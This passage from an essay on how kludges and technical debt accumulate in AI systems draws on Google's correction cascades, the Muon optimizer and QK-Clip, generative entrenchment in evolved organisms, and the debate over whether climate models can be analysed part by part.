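A designer that makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements will never leave the top left cell, because both neighbouring cells are worse. Half a repair also makes the system worse, since an overestimate of 1 leaves it wrong by 1. Making both changes at once leads to the bottom right cell, a simpler system with no hidden fault, but the score doesn't improve, so the rule gives the designer no reason to make them. Sculley and colleagues call this an *improvement deadlock*, in which making any single component more accurate makes the system worse.

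The deadlock is easy to resolve if model 2 can be retrained with little effort, because once model 2 trains on the repaired model 1, it learns to subtract nothing. The deadlock is harder to resolve when model 2 belongs to someone else, when retraining takes a lot of time or compute, or when there are ten such corrections, each trained on the output of the one below, and all ten must be retrained in order.

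The example also bears on opacity. If model 1 overestimates by $b$ and model 2 subtracts $c$, the system's error is $|b-c|$. An overestimate of 50 with a correction of 50 gets the same score as a system with no faults, so $b$ can't be inferred from the score. Someone reading model 2 also can't use facts about deliveries to explain why it subtracts 2, because the subtraction corrects model 1's overestimate.

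Here an investigator can still find the reason quickly by comparing model 1's predictions with real delivery times. Most design choices can't be checked this way. Nobody can look up the correct weight decay or learning rate, so if one setting compensates for an oddity in another, no outside standard shows which one is off. I therefore expect cascades among design choices to be harder to diagnose than the ones at Google.

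### Hidden users, small gains and dead code

A correction cascade can also form without anyone knowing. Engineers often write a model's predictions to a log, and other teams start using them without telling the model's owners. Sculley and colleagues call these teams' systems *undeclared consumers*. If the predictions were slightly wrong, the consumers will have adapted to the error, and correcting it may break them. A single AI designer that can read a company's whole code base has an advantage over separate human teams, because it can search for every program that opens the log. But a code search won't find a dependency that exists only in numerical values, such as a learning rate that happens to suit one kind of normalization.

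Other debts come from keeping unnecessary inputs. A *legacy feature* is an input that was useful when engineers added it but has since been made redundant by newer inputs. Sculley and colleagues describe a company that changes its product numbers and leaves both the old and new numbers in the model. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the predictions for older products fail. Engineers also keep *ε-features*, which add complexity for a tiny gain in accuracy, and *bundled features*, which they test and accept as a group even though some contribute nothing.

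The AI designer's rule lets in many useless components. Suppose it tries 200 changes that have no effect and compares each with a fresh run of the current system. Random variation will make about half of them look like improvements, so about 100 useless components enter the system. If the rule required a gain of at least two standard deviations of the difference between runs, only four or five would get in. People make the same mistake, but few would tolerate maintaining 100 useless parts. Anyone who wants to explain the system must first discover that these parts do nothing, and by then a later component may depend on one of them.

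*Glue code* moves data into and out of general-purpose software packages. Sculley and colleagues estimate that it can make up 95% of a mature system, and it makes trying a different package a lot of work. *Dead experimental codepaths* are branches left in working programs after old experiments. A switch turns each branch on or off. Leaving in one more branch takes little work, but nobody tests every combination of switches. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete branches like these behaved unexpectedly.

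Sculley and colleagues observed all of these mechanisms in systems designed by people, and some might be rarer with AI designers. The researchers attribute bundled features to deadlines and much glue code to the separation of researchers from engineers, and an AI designer need not have either problem. Cascades and ε-features arise when designers keep the changes that raise a score, so a designer that tries more changes will produce more of them. The mechanisms also grow differently. Useless features add up one at a time, but repairs get harder as models are added to a cascade, and each new switch doubles the number of untested settings.

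### Muon and QK-Clip

A training recipe from 2025 shows how people handle a component with a bad side effect. Muon is an optimizer that treats a whole matrix of weights as one object. One can split any matrix $M$ into a set of directions, each with a strength called a singular value:

$$M = U\Sigma V^\top$$

$U$ and $V$ hold the directions, and $\Sigma$ holds their strengths. In an ordinary training step, a few directions are much stronger than the rest. Muon replaces the step with approximately $UV^\top$, which gives every direction the same strength. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites evidence that this makes training twice as efficient as it is with AdamW, the usual optimizer.

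The side effect appeared in attention, the part of a transformer that lets each word draw on other words. Each attention *head* scores pairs of words by multiplying a query vector from one by a key vector from the other. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a trillion-weight language model. In a trial with a 53-billion-weight model, Muon drove the largest attention scores above 1,000. Scores that high usually cause sudden jumps in the error and sometimes ruin the training run.

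Their repair, QK-Clip, checks each head's largest score $S$ after every training step. If $S$ exceeds a limit $\tau$, which they set at 100, it shrinks the matrices that produce the queries and keys:

$$W_q \leftarrow \sqrt{\tau/S}\;W_q, \qquad W_k \leftarrow \sqrt{\tau/S}\;W_k$$

If a head's largest score is 400, clipping halves both matrices, which cuts their product to a quarter and returns the score to 100. (The version for Kimi K2's type of attention divides the shrinking slightly differently, to avoid changing a part of the keys that all heads share.) The full model then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, without any jumps in the error. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads needed clipping at least once, and none needed it after that.

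In *QK-Clip*, Su Jianlin (苏剑林, 2025) recounts how the team arrived at this method. Lowering the learning rates for the queries and keys didn't work, nor did increasing their weight decay. Capping the attention scores kept the capped values small, but the underlying values continued to grow. The team couldn't use the obvious solution, normalizing the queries and keys, because Kimi K2 saves memory by never fully reconstructing its keys when in use. Normalizing only the available parts controlled the scores but badly damaged performance on long texts. The first version of QK-Clip shrank every head in a layer when only a few had a problem, which the team also corrected.

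Su calls QK-Clip an "antibiotic", perhaps not the most elegant treatment but a direct and effective one. It is inelegant like a kludge but better understood, since simple algebra explains why it holds the scores down. Why Muon inflates the scores remains uncertain. *Kimi K2* hypothesizes that Muon's steps, being equally strong in all directions, are more likely to line up with directions that are already strong in the weights and reinforce them. The only evidence is indirect and comes from an earlier model, whose weights had more even singular values under Muon than under Adam. Su suggests that weight decay brought the scores down after step 70,000, which is plausible but untested. The ablation showed only that clipping does no harm in a 3-billion-weight model, where the scores seldom explode.

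Researchers disagree about why Muon works. The usual explanation is that making all directions equally strong gives the best step under a particular geometric measure of size. Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Muon is Not That Special*, tested this by building a deliberately absurd optimizer that replaces the singular values with random numbers. It closely matched Muon on small language models. They propose that Muon works because it keeps the size of each step close to the best size. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) attributes Muon's success to better learning of rare associations. The team was therefore able to build and explain its repair, QK-Clip, without an agreed explanation of why Muon works.

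Later work supports calling QK-Clip understood. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, used Muon for a model whose attention does allow normalization. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that normalizing the queries and keys prevented the explosion, so the designers left QK-Clip out. They could do so safely because they knew what it was for. *Motif 3* (2026) keeps QK-Clip and adapts it to a different type of attention. Other work aims to make such repairs unnecessary. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives an optimizer from a principle. This optimizer limits the size of the weights as well as the steps, whereas Muon lets the weights drift.

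The limits of QK-Clip are also becoming clearer. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) studies a setting where a student model learns from a teacher version of itself. Attention scores don't grow there, so clipping is unnecessary. It is harmful with one variant of Muon, which uses the difference between the two models' weights to guide training. Clipping shrinks only the student's weights, which corrupts that difference. The new optimizer was in effect a consumer of the weights that QK-Clip's inventors had not planned for. The researchers traced the conflict and found that shrinking the teacher's weights by the same factor removes the unwanted offset.

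Muon has at least one more side effect, which is less well understood. Many large models now contain *experts*, which are sub-networks, and a router that divides the text among them. To make the experts share the work evenly, designers adjust a correction for each one. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, found that Muon roughly doubled the spread of corrections needed in the first such layer, though he had expected the opposite. In the smaller of his two models, halving Muon's learning rate removed about three quarters of the increase and slightly improved the results, so part of the problem was the learning rate rather than Muon itself.

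Developers disagree about whether Muon should train the router, and Hernanz found no model report with data comparing the options. He also reports that the experts in early runs of Trinity Large, a model trained with Muon, stopped sharing the work. Its designers, in a hurry to rescue an expensive run, made six changes at once and ran no ablation to find out which helped. The changes are a bundle in Sculley and colleagues' sense, and any later designer who copies the recipe inherits all six.

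### Debt and opacity

Technical debt makes a system hard to change, and opacity is a lack of explanation, so a system can have much of one and little of the other. Programmers in the 1990s knew why two-digit years would fail in 2000, but repairing them still cost billions. Conversely, a designer can replace SwiGLU with an ordinary layer in the next model by editing a line or two, yet for years nobody could say why SwiGLU helped. QK-Clip seems to be gaining debt while staying well understood. Optimizer code and attention code used to be separate, but SandAI's *Support Muon QK-Clip* explains that the optimizer now needs the maximum score from inside the attention calculation. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes support for QK-Clip in several layers of Nvidia's software.

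Technical debt and opacity increase each other. Debt makes ablations harder, because researchers who remove a component must repair everything that breaks before they can test the system without it. They therefore run fewer ablations and explain less. Opacity adds to debt because engineers are reluctant to delete a part when they don't know what it does. Still, high debt doesn't show that opacity is compounding unless there is also evidence that explanations became harder to find.

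Sculley and colleagues don't show this, and didn't set out to. They report the experience of engineers at one company. They don't measure how common each mechanism is, and they acknowledge that technical debt has no strict metric. Later researchers have mostly counted *self-admitted* technical debt, meaning comments in which programmers concede that code is temporary or poor. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (2026) extends this work to programs built around language models. It cites an earlier study by Bhatia and colleagues, who compared 318 machine-learning projects with 318 others and found twice the density of such comments in the machine-learning projects.

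That result agrees with the 2015 paper's claim that machine-learning systems accumulate extra technical debt, though it could also mean that machine-learning programmers admit their shortcuts more readily. It is weak evidence about whether opacity compounds, because a count of comments can't show whether one shortcut makes the next one worse. The count also misses any unexplained component whose author didn't see a problem, such as SwiGLU.

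### Whether cheap labour pays the debt

The 2015 paper proposes remedies for most of the mechanisms. To avoid a correction cascade, engineers can give model 1 the extra inputs it needs to learn the correction itself, or build a separate model. They can require every consumer of a model's output to register for access, and keep a frozen copy of any signal that others rely on. They can label data sources so that software can trace dependencies, wrap outside packages in a common interface, and regularly delete old experimental branches. To find useless features, they can remove each in turn and measure the effect. Teams can also reward people for deleting things as much as for improving accuracy.

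Much of this is tedious work that human teams put off, and AI agents could do it with little effort. Tracing dependencies, labelling data and removing dead branches mostly require reading a lot of code. The reference article *Technical debt* quotes the computer scientist Meir Lehman's 1980 law that a program under continual change grows more complex "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it". AI agents make that work more feasible, but they also make it easier to add code. A designer that can write glue code with almost no effort has less reason to design systems that don't need it.

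Cheap labour helps much less with remedies that depend on experiments. Testing a large language model's components by removing them takes one training run per component, and most of the cost of a run is computing. The test can also be misleading. In the delivery example, removing model 2 raises the error from 0 to 2, so model 2 appears valuable even though it only cancels a fault.

Rewarding deletion may be the most useful remedy for an AI designer, because it only requires changing the rule for choosing between systems. A designer told to prefer the simpler of two systems with equal scores would accept the system in the bottom right cell of the table, provided it tried both changes together. It would also remove most of the 100 useless components. But tidier code doesn't explain why a method works. If an agent rewrote every line of Muon so that the next engineer could change it in minutes,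 people would still know no more about why Muon works.

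## How evolved organisms come to depend on their kludges

In evolution, a much older process than AI design, genes mutate at random, and the mutations that help organisms survive and reproduce tend to spread. This has produced many parts that look like kludges but that organisms cannot live without. Biologists have worked out several ways in which this dependence arises. They can also undo an early change hundreds of generations later and see what breaks, a test that engineers of large AI systems can seldom afford.

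### Generative entrenchment

The philosopher of biology Wimsatt, working with Jeffrey Schank, called this kind of dependence *generative entrenchment*. The more the rest of a system's structure or activity depends on a part, the more entrenched that part is. Changing a heavily entrenched part is likely to break many other things, so these parts tend to stay the same while others evolve. Mammals, for example, range from about 2 grams to 200 tons but share one basic body plan. In *Engineering Design Principles in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), Wimsatt extends the idea to technology. He also notes a parallel with deep learning, in which training improves a network by reinforcing whatever helps, without any architectural plan.

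The earlier example of components A and B can show how to measure entrenchment. Suppose a designer adds a third component, C, and tunes it with A and B in place. The full system scores 60, and the same system without A scores 45.

| Other components present | Score with A | Score without A | Cost of removing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 50 | 4 |
| B | 57 | 49 | 8 |
| B and C | 60 | 45 | 15 |

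A's code has not changed, but the loss from removing it has almost quadrupled. The final loss of 15 points is larger than the 10 points that all three components added together, because B and C do harm when A is missing. In the interaction formula, 4 of the 15 points are A's own effect and the other 11 come from its interactions with B and C. An engineer who removes A from the finished system and measures a loss of 15 has therefore mostly measured how much B and C rely on A.

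The loss from removing A doesn't have to grow as parts are added. If C had done the same job as A, the loss would have shrunk, as seems to have happened with double Q-learning in Rainbow. The 15 points are also only the immediate loss. If the designer retuned B and C to work without A and reached 58, the lasting loss would be 2 points.

### Dependence without improvement

Every addition in the table raised the score. Dependence can also grow when nothing improves, through a process that the biologist Arlin Stoltzfus named *constructive neutral evolution* in 1999. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a clock. A powered central gear drives the gears for the hours, minutes and seconds. Someone adds another gear with its own power source, and the clock keeps time as before. Then the central gear loses its power. The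 new gear keeps the clock running as well as before, but removing it would now stop the clock.

Their main biological example comes from kinetoplastids, a group of single-celled organisms that includes some parasites. Kinetoplastid mitochondria, the compartments that supply the cell with energy, contain some genes whose RNA copies must be edited before the cell can make proteins from them. Enzymes insert and delete letters in the RNA, and small pieces of "guide" RNA determine where. The result is an ordinary protein, which related species make from genes that need no editing.

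The proposed history starts with an *excess capacity*, an ability that natural selection had not favoured and that the cell could have lost without harm. The ancestors of kinetoplastids probably had enzymes that did other jobs. Together with the first guide RNAs, these enzymes could edit dozens of places in many genes, although no gene yet needed editing.

A mutation that deleted a letter would normally ruin a gene, but it did no harm in a cell that could already put the letter back. Harmless mutations can spread through *random genetic drift*, meaning luck in which individuals reproduce. Drift has the strongest effect in small populations, where it can spread even slightly harmful mutations.

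These genes lose letters much more often than they gain them, and this *biased variation* made the damage build up. If mutations had damaged and repaired genes equally often, drift would have had no consistent direction. Once the damage had built up, *purifying selection*, the elimination of harmful mutations, kept the editing machinery in place, because a cell that lost it could no longer use those genes.

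The cell's proteins were no better at the end than at the beginning. The correction came before the fault and allowed it to appear, so the organism never had a problem to solve. In the correction cascades at Google, by contrast, engineers found a fault and then added a correction.

Something similar could happen in an AI system. Suppose a designer adds a cap on the size of training updates and keeps it because of a lucky test score, although no update in the current system is large enough to reach it. Later, a designer adopts a setting that produces enormous updates. The test score doesn't drop, because the cap limits them. Removing the cap would now ruin training, and anyone who ran that ablation would conclude that the cap had greatly improved the system, even though the system is no better than it was before either change.

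How much of life evolved this way is uncertain. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues acknowledge that the case that RNA editing did so rests more on logic than on experiment, and that the theory is not yet quantitative. Some biologists think selection favoured editing from the start. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues think the best test is to rebuild an ancestral part and find out what it could do.

### The proton pump of fungi

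Gregory Finnigan, Joe Thornton and colleagues ran such a test in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (2012). Cells use a pump to keep their compartments at the right acidity, and part of the pump is a ring of proteins that carries hydrogen ions across a membrane. The ring contains two kinds of protein in animals and plants but three in fungi, where the pump fails if any of the three is missing.

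According to the University of Chicago's *Scientists use ‘molecular time travel’ to recreate evolution of complexity*, the researchers compared the genes of 139 modern ring proteins to calculate the most likely sequences of their ancestors, which existed more than 800 million years ago. They then made the ancestral genes and put them into living yeast. The gene for the third protein began as an accidental copy of the gene for one of the other two. HHMI (2012), a medical institute that helped fund the work, reports that two ancestral proteins from before the copying could replace all three modern ones, while each protein from after it could replace only one.

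The researchers also fused ancestral proteins together in fixed orders to learn which positions each could occupy. The protein from before the copying fitted five of the ring's six positions. Each of the two copies had lost the ability to bind to certain neighbours, and they had lost different ones, so a complete ring needed both. A single historical mutation in each copy was enough to create this need. Thornton's summary was that "complexity increased because protein functions were lost, not gained". (Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues give the ring ten positions instead of six, but the growth experiments don't depend on the number.)

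The ring shows how entrenchment can mislead someone looking for an explanation. Deleting the third protein disables the pump, so a biologist might reasonably search for its special job. As far as anyone knows, it does no job that the two-protein ring didn't already do. The cell needs it because of what the other copy lost, and studying the third protein alone would not reveal this.

The ring also shows that an entrenched part can be easy to understand once someone finds the right experiment. Two mutations explain a dependence that has lasted hundreds of millions of years.

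Doolittle (2012), in *A ratchet for protein complexity*, pointed out that nobody can ever rule out a hidden advantage, though he thought neutrality the most justifiable assumption. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* reports at least eight other gene duplications that resemble the split in fungi. This repetition suggests that the change happens easily, but a hidden advantage would also make it recur. The advantage is plain in other molecules, such as hemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood. Researchers who rebuilt its ancestors found that the step from two joined proteins to four immediately gave the molecule useful new properties.

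Organisms can also shed some of this complexity. Many genes contain stretches called introns, which the cell must cut out of the RNA copy before using it. The ancestors of these introns could cut themselves out. Most complex cells now need the spliceosome, a machine made of five RNA molecules and over a hundred proteins, to remove them. Vosseberg and Snel (2017), in *Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis*, attribute most of this added complexity to neutral evolution, but note that the spliceosome later became simpler in species with streamlined genomes.

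### Undoing old changes in yeast and influenza

The yeast experiment that supported Simon's idea of near-decomposability also measured entrenchment directly. After the populations had evolved, Rojas Echenique and colleagues tried to put the deleted gene back in 270 of them and succeeded in 100. In most of these 100, the mutations accumulated since the deletion also helped yeast that had the gene, so the yeast had not come to depend on the deletion.

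The exceptions were the descendants of three of the deletion strains. Their new mutations were strongly beneficial while the gene was missing but strongly harmful when it was restored. Restoring the gene at the start would have greatly improved fitness, but after 500 generations it no longer helped. Each of these three deletions had initially lowered fitness by 23 to 25% per generation, more than any of the other 34 in the experiment. The strongest dependence may have evolved after the most harmful deletions because they left more to compensate for, but three cases are too few to be sure.

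The researchers could fully explain one of the three. Yeast makes adenine, a building block of DNA, in a series of steps. Without the gene *ADE2*, the series stops partway and a toxic intermediate builds up. In all five populations the researchers sequenced, a mutation had broken an earlier step, so the toxin no longer formed. Restoring *ADE2* then had no effect, because the cell no longer made the material the gene's product works on. The researchers had expected something like this and included *ADE2* as a check on their method.

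The other two cases are still unclear. For one deletion, the researchers found mutations in genes involved in energy production but could not say how these compensated for the loss. For the other, they found no compensating mutation. Missing records were not the obstacle, since the researchers had made the deletions themselves and had frozen samples of each population every 100 generations. But they sequenced only five populations across the two cases, using a method that misses some kinds of mutation, so more work might well explain both.

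Three may also be an undercount. For six of the deletions, reversal did not succeed in any population. The technique may have failed, for instance if the cells had doubled their chromosomes. Or restoring the gene may have killed the cells, which would be the most extreme form of entrenchment.

A change in the influenza virus became entrenched within about two years. In *Pleiotropic mutational effects on function and stability constrain the antigenic evolution*, Yu, Kikawa and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of nearly all 9,576 possible single changes to the outer part of hemagglutinin, the protein that the virus uses to enter cells, in a strain from 2022. They used modified viruses that can enter a cell once but cannot cause disease.

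In 2020 a new amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins, appeared at position 195 and spread throughout the human H3N2 strains. It allowed two later changes, at positions 159 and 160, which help the virus escape antibodies. With the old amino acid at 195, these two changes weaken the virus's binding to cells. When Yu and colleagues put the old amino acid back into the 2022 strain, the amount of infectious virus fell more than a hundredfold. Position 195 corresponds to component A, and positions 159 and 160 correspond to B and C.

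Interactions that built up over the virus's history ruled out one change but made another possible. A change at position 140 helps the virus escape some people's antibodies, but it reduced the amount of infectious virus almost fortyfold in a strain from 2009. It has little effect on that amount in the 2022 strain, and by 2022 the change had spread widely.

### How common entrenchment is

Yu and colleagues found entrenchment in hemagglutinin mainly in the pocket where the protein attaches to a cell. Elsewhere, the virus could take back all but one of its earlier amino acids and still enter cells. When the researchers instead measured how well the protein withstands acid, they found only one mildly harmful reversal anywhere. Whether a change counts as entrenched can therefore depend on which property researchers test.

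*Mapping mutational effects along the evolutionary landscape of HIV envelope* (Haddox, Dingens and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern in HIV. It compared two versions of the virus's surface protein that differ at more than 100 positions. Most positions tolerated the same amino acids in both versions, and only 30 had clearly shifted. But many of the 30 did not touch any position that differed between the versions. The interactions were fairly rare, but a researcher who looked only at neighbouring parts would have missed many of them.

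The strongest evidence against widespread entrenchment comes from simulations by Schmelkin, Carnevale and colleagues (2025), in *Entrenchment and contingency in neutral protein evolution with epistasis*, which Schmelkin, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Epistasis plays a limited role in driving entrenchment during neutral protein evolution*, developed further. They give each protein an energy $\varphi$, which serves as a rough stand-in for how well it works:

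$$\varphi = -\sum_i h_i(\sigma_i) - \sum_{i<j} e_{ij}(\sigma_i,\sigma_j)$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the amino acid at position $i$. The term $h_i$ measures how well it suits that position, and $e_{ij}$ measures how well the amino acids at positions $i$ and $j$ go together. Like the formula for component scores, this one adds single effects and interactions, but it includes interactions only between pairs. An earlier group had estimated the values of $h_i$ and $e_{ij}$ from 26,346 related protein sequences and had found considerable entrenchment in its simulations even without adaptation.

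Schmelkin and colleagues suspected that those simulations accepted too many changes. They calculated the energy of each protein in up to 100 vertebrate species and found that it stayed within a narrow range. In the earlier simulations, a protein could leave its range after as few as three changes. So they reran the simulations, rejecting any change that took a protein outside its range.

With this rule, most of the entrenchment disappeared. One protein with 268 positions ended up with an average of 52 differences from its ancestor. The researchers put the ancestral amino acid back at each changed position, one at a time. Across all the proteins they tested in this family, about 98% of these reversals left the energy within its normal range. They conclude that interactions alone produce little entrenchment, and that strong entrenchment in nature probably reflects adaptation or some other departure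 from neutral evolution.

This is good evidence that old parts can remain easy to remove from a system with many interactions. How far it applies to AI designers depends on the model's assumptions. The model omits separate terms for interactions among three or more positions, which Schmelkin and colleagues say could increase entrenchment. It also rejects any change that greatly raises or lowers the energy, whereas an AI designer looks for changes that make a big difference. The result is therefore most relevant to useless components that enter a system through lucky test scores. It suggests that most of them would stay easy to remove, even after many more had been added.

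The yeast and influenza cases fit this reading, since both involved strong selection. The fungal ring fits less well, because it seems to have become entrenched without any advantage. But its history began with an extra copy of a gene, whereas the simulations only swap amino acids within a protein of fixed length. Adding a part that can take over another part's work may create dependence more readily than adjusting existing parts. If so, a redundant module in an AI system deserves more suspicion than a slightly altered setting.

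### A genome with everything optional removed

Biologists can test how well they understand an organism's parts by removing everything it can do without and asking what the rest is for. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute did this with *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium with an unusually small genome. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that their first minimal genome, designed from what biologists already knew about the bacterium's genes, did not produce a living cell.

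The team then broke genes at random in a 901-gene version of the bacterium to learn which ones it needed. They also had to watch for redundant pairs, where the cell could survive losing either gene but not both. In 2016 they produced JCVI-syn3.0, which has 438 genes for proteins and 35 for RNA molecules. Its population takes about three hours to double, compared with one hour for the original bacterium.

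*Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that when the team published the genome, nobody could assign a specific function to 149 of its genes, about 31%. Biologists could not place 79 of these in even a broad functional category. They could read every letter of the genes and knew that the cell needed nearly all of them, but not why. In the terms used for AI components, these genes had reached the second grade of explanation but not the third.

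Researchers have since proposed functions for several dozen of the unexplained genes. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, recommended looking for functions as an engineer would, starting from the jobs that any cell has to get done. Cells often do these jobs with kludges, recruiting whatever structures already exist. Some of the unexplained genes probably neutralize toxic by-products or clear away damaged proteins, jobs that earlier researchers had overlooked.

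Ten years after the genome appeared, *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) still put the share of genes with unknown functions at about 15%. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 31%, because the earlier one also counted genes whose general type was known. The researchers compared the sequences and predicted shapes of 56 of the least understood proteins with those of known proteins. They found informative resemblances for 16, which have not yet been tested experimentally. The other 40 remain unexplained.

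One of the 16 resembles an antitoxin, a molecule that protects a bacterium from a poison it makes itself. The designers of JCVI-syn3.0 had already removed the gene for the matching toxin, so the cell should no longer need that protection, but it still grows more slowly without the protein. Mushegian and colleagues suggest that the protein has another job, which nobody has identified. An engineer could likewise find that removing a correction from an AI system does damage even after someone has repaired the original fault.

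This record weakens the claim that explanations become unobtainable, since biologists are recovering some of them without a designer's notes. It provides less evidence on whether dependence itself makes genes harder to explain, because the unexplained proteins also tend to be short and have few recognizable relatives, which may be why biologists did not understand them. Researchers also had ten years to study a genome that stayed the same, whereas an AI system under development would keep gaining new parts.

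### Where AI designers differ from evolution

An AI designer that keeps whatever raises the score has the same weakness as natural selection, because parts score no higher for being easy to remove later. But three differences could make entrenchment less of a problem for AI systems.

A mutation gets no advantage today from leaving the virus more options in ten years, but a designer can look ahead. Before adopting C, it can test whether C also works without A and choose a version that does. Such a designer would be aiming at what Wimsatt calls *quasi-independence*, the possibility of changing one part without disrupting the rest. It still has to run the extra tests, however, and accept a slightly lower score whenever the more independent version of C is the weaker one.

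Foresight also allows a designer to accept a worse version temporarily in order to reach a better one. A virus that reverted to its old amino acid at position 195 would lose out to its competitors long before it could undo the changes at 159 and 160. An AI designer can make all three changes at once, or set a poor version aside and improve it. In the A, B and C example, that turns an immediate loss of 15 points into a lasting loss of 2. But this requires retraining, so a designer on a tight budget may be almost as stuck as the virus.

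AI laboratories can also keep better records. Finnigan and colleagues had to infer their ancestral proteins from 139 modern descendants, but an AI laboratory can store every earlier version of a system and run any of them again. It can measure the loss from removing A in each generation and notice when that loss rises from 4 to 8 to 15. Stored versions show what changed and when a dependence began, but not necessarily why, as the two unexplained yeast deletions illustrate.

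Finally, designers can start again from scratch, which evolution cannot do. Transformers replaced LSTMs this way, and nobody had to work out how the older design worked first. A rewrite that must keep everything the old system could do is much harder, because the designer has to know which parts mattered and what they did. The Venter Institute's first minimal genome was such a rewrite. Its designers could make any DNA sequence they liked, but they didn't know enough about what the cell needed, so they had to go back to breaking genes to find out.

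## The dispute over whether climate models can be analysed part by part

Climate scientists have extended their models piece by piece for decades, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can still tell what each piece contributes. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argued that for the most part nobody can. Their reasons would apply to any stack whose designers tuned each part to the others, so the dispute is a good test of whether human-made kludges can accumulate until nobody can analyse them.

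A global climate model is a computer program that divides the atmosphere and oceans into boxes and calculates how air, water and heat move between them. It runs to several million lines of code, according to *Multi model ensembles in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020). The large-scale motion follows well-established physics, such as the equations of fluid flow. Clouds and turbulence are mostly much smaller than a box, so the program can't calculate them directly. Modellers instead write a *parameterization*, a sub-model that estimates the total effect of these small processes on each box.

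Parameterizations contain numbers that nobody can derive from theory. One such number might control how readily air takes up moisture. Modellers *tune* it by running the whole model, comparing the model's rainfall or cloud cover with observations, and adjusting the number until the match improves. Lenhard (2016) notes in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* that a cloud scheme typically has more than two dozen such numbers, most of them without clear physical meaning.

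### The case against analysis

Lenhard and Winsberg first point out that the parts of a climate model affect one another at every step of a run, so scientists can't work out each part's result separately and then combine the results. For example, clouds block sunlight, which cools the ground, which reduces evaporation, which changes the clouds. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, illustrates the point before disputing the conclusion. Suppose scientists install a new cloud scheme and the simulated climate changes. On Lenhard and Winsberg's account, the scientists can't tell whether the change comes from the new clouds' interaction with the model's chemistry, with its vegetation or with something else.

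Modellers also tie the parts together through the way they develop them. They build and test each parameterization inside a model that already contains the others, so every later choice reflects the accumulated effects of earlier ones. Lenhard and Winsberg use the term *fuzzy modularity* for the result, in which the code has separate parts but studying them separately doesn't break the problem into smaller ones. Tuning also hides errors, because modellers judge a parameter in one part by its effect on the global result. For example, if the clouds reflect too much sunlight, a modeller might correct the total reflection by making the sea ice too dark. The planet's temperature then looks right even though both parts are wrong.

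Many of these adjustments are kludges. The philosopher Andy Clark, whom Lenhard quotes, described a kludge in 1987 as "something functional but somehow messy and unsatisfying". Lenhard and Winsberg add that modellers fit a kludge to the whole model and the performance measures in use at the time. It may not suit a later version. Clark also observed that a part can be a kludge in a large system but a good solution to a somewhat different job in a smaller one. Someone who meets the part only in the large system may therefore need to know about the smaller one to make sense of it.

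Finally, later parts come to depend on earlier ones, including kludges, as in the generative entrenchment Wimsatt described in organisms. Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that these features together prevent *analytic understanding*, the ability to say how much each sub-model contributes to the whole model's successes and failures. Their wording ranges from "extremely difficult" to "impossible", and the difference matters for the replies to their argument. If they are right, a failed test counts against the whole model without identifying a part to repair, which philosophers call *confirmation holism*. For this reason, they also expect rival models to keep giving different forecasts.

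They support the argument with the history of model comparisons. The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, which began in 1989, had 31 groups run their models under the same conditions. One goal was to trace the models' strengths and weaknesses to particular components. A review in the late 1990s conceded that some errors remained unexplained, and the goal almost disappeared from the proposals in a successor project.

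### Why success makes it worse

Lenhard later extended the argument to computer simulation in general, in a paper whose final version came out in 2018. He argues that modularity erodes mainly because of tuning, rather than careless programming. Tuning lets scientists simulate things that theory alone can't handle, but it also makes the simulation's parts depend on one another.

His example from chemistry is density functional theory, a method from the 1960s for calculating how electrons behave in molecules. Versions with few adjustable numbers worked for simple crystals but were too inaccurate for most chemists. Around 1990, versions with many adjustable numbers became accurate enough, and the method is now used throughout science. But those versions make it hard to work out why the predictions succeed.

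Tuning also makes it harder to replace an old part with a better one. A cloud scheme with a sounder theoretical basis takes years to develop, and by then modellers have already tuned the older scheme to the rest of the model. An AI designer that compared the two by swapping in the new scheme, without retuning the rest, would usually keep the old one.

Analysing a model part by part gets harder when one group builds on another's work. Lenhard says hurricane researchers typically take a general atmospheric model from a trusted centre without knowing exactly how its makers tuned it. When the model behaves wrongly, they add something to their own part to compensate. He also visited a laboratory where chemical engineers relied on a commercial package. They couldn't see its code but knew it was poor, so they wrote adjustments around it. These are correction cascades like the ones at Google, except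 that the people adding the corrections couldn't inspect what they were correcting.

Lenhard disputes Herbert Simon's claim that nearly decomposable systems stay manageable. Simon told a parable of two watchmakers whose unfinished work falls apart whenever the telephone rings. One builds each watch from stable groups of ten pieces, so each interruption undoes little work, while the other assembles a thousand pieces one by one and keeps having to start again. Lenhard objects that a watch has clearly identifiable mechanisms that join in known ways, whereas modellers alter each part of a simulation to suit the others as they build it.

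He concedes that holism comes in degrees and that sustained refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does, can keep a system orderly. But the refactored code would still contain the same tuned numbers, and the same errors would still offset one another.

### Errors that modellers have traced

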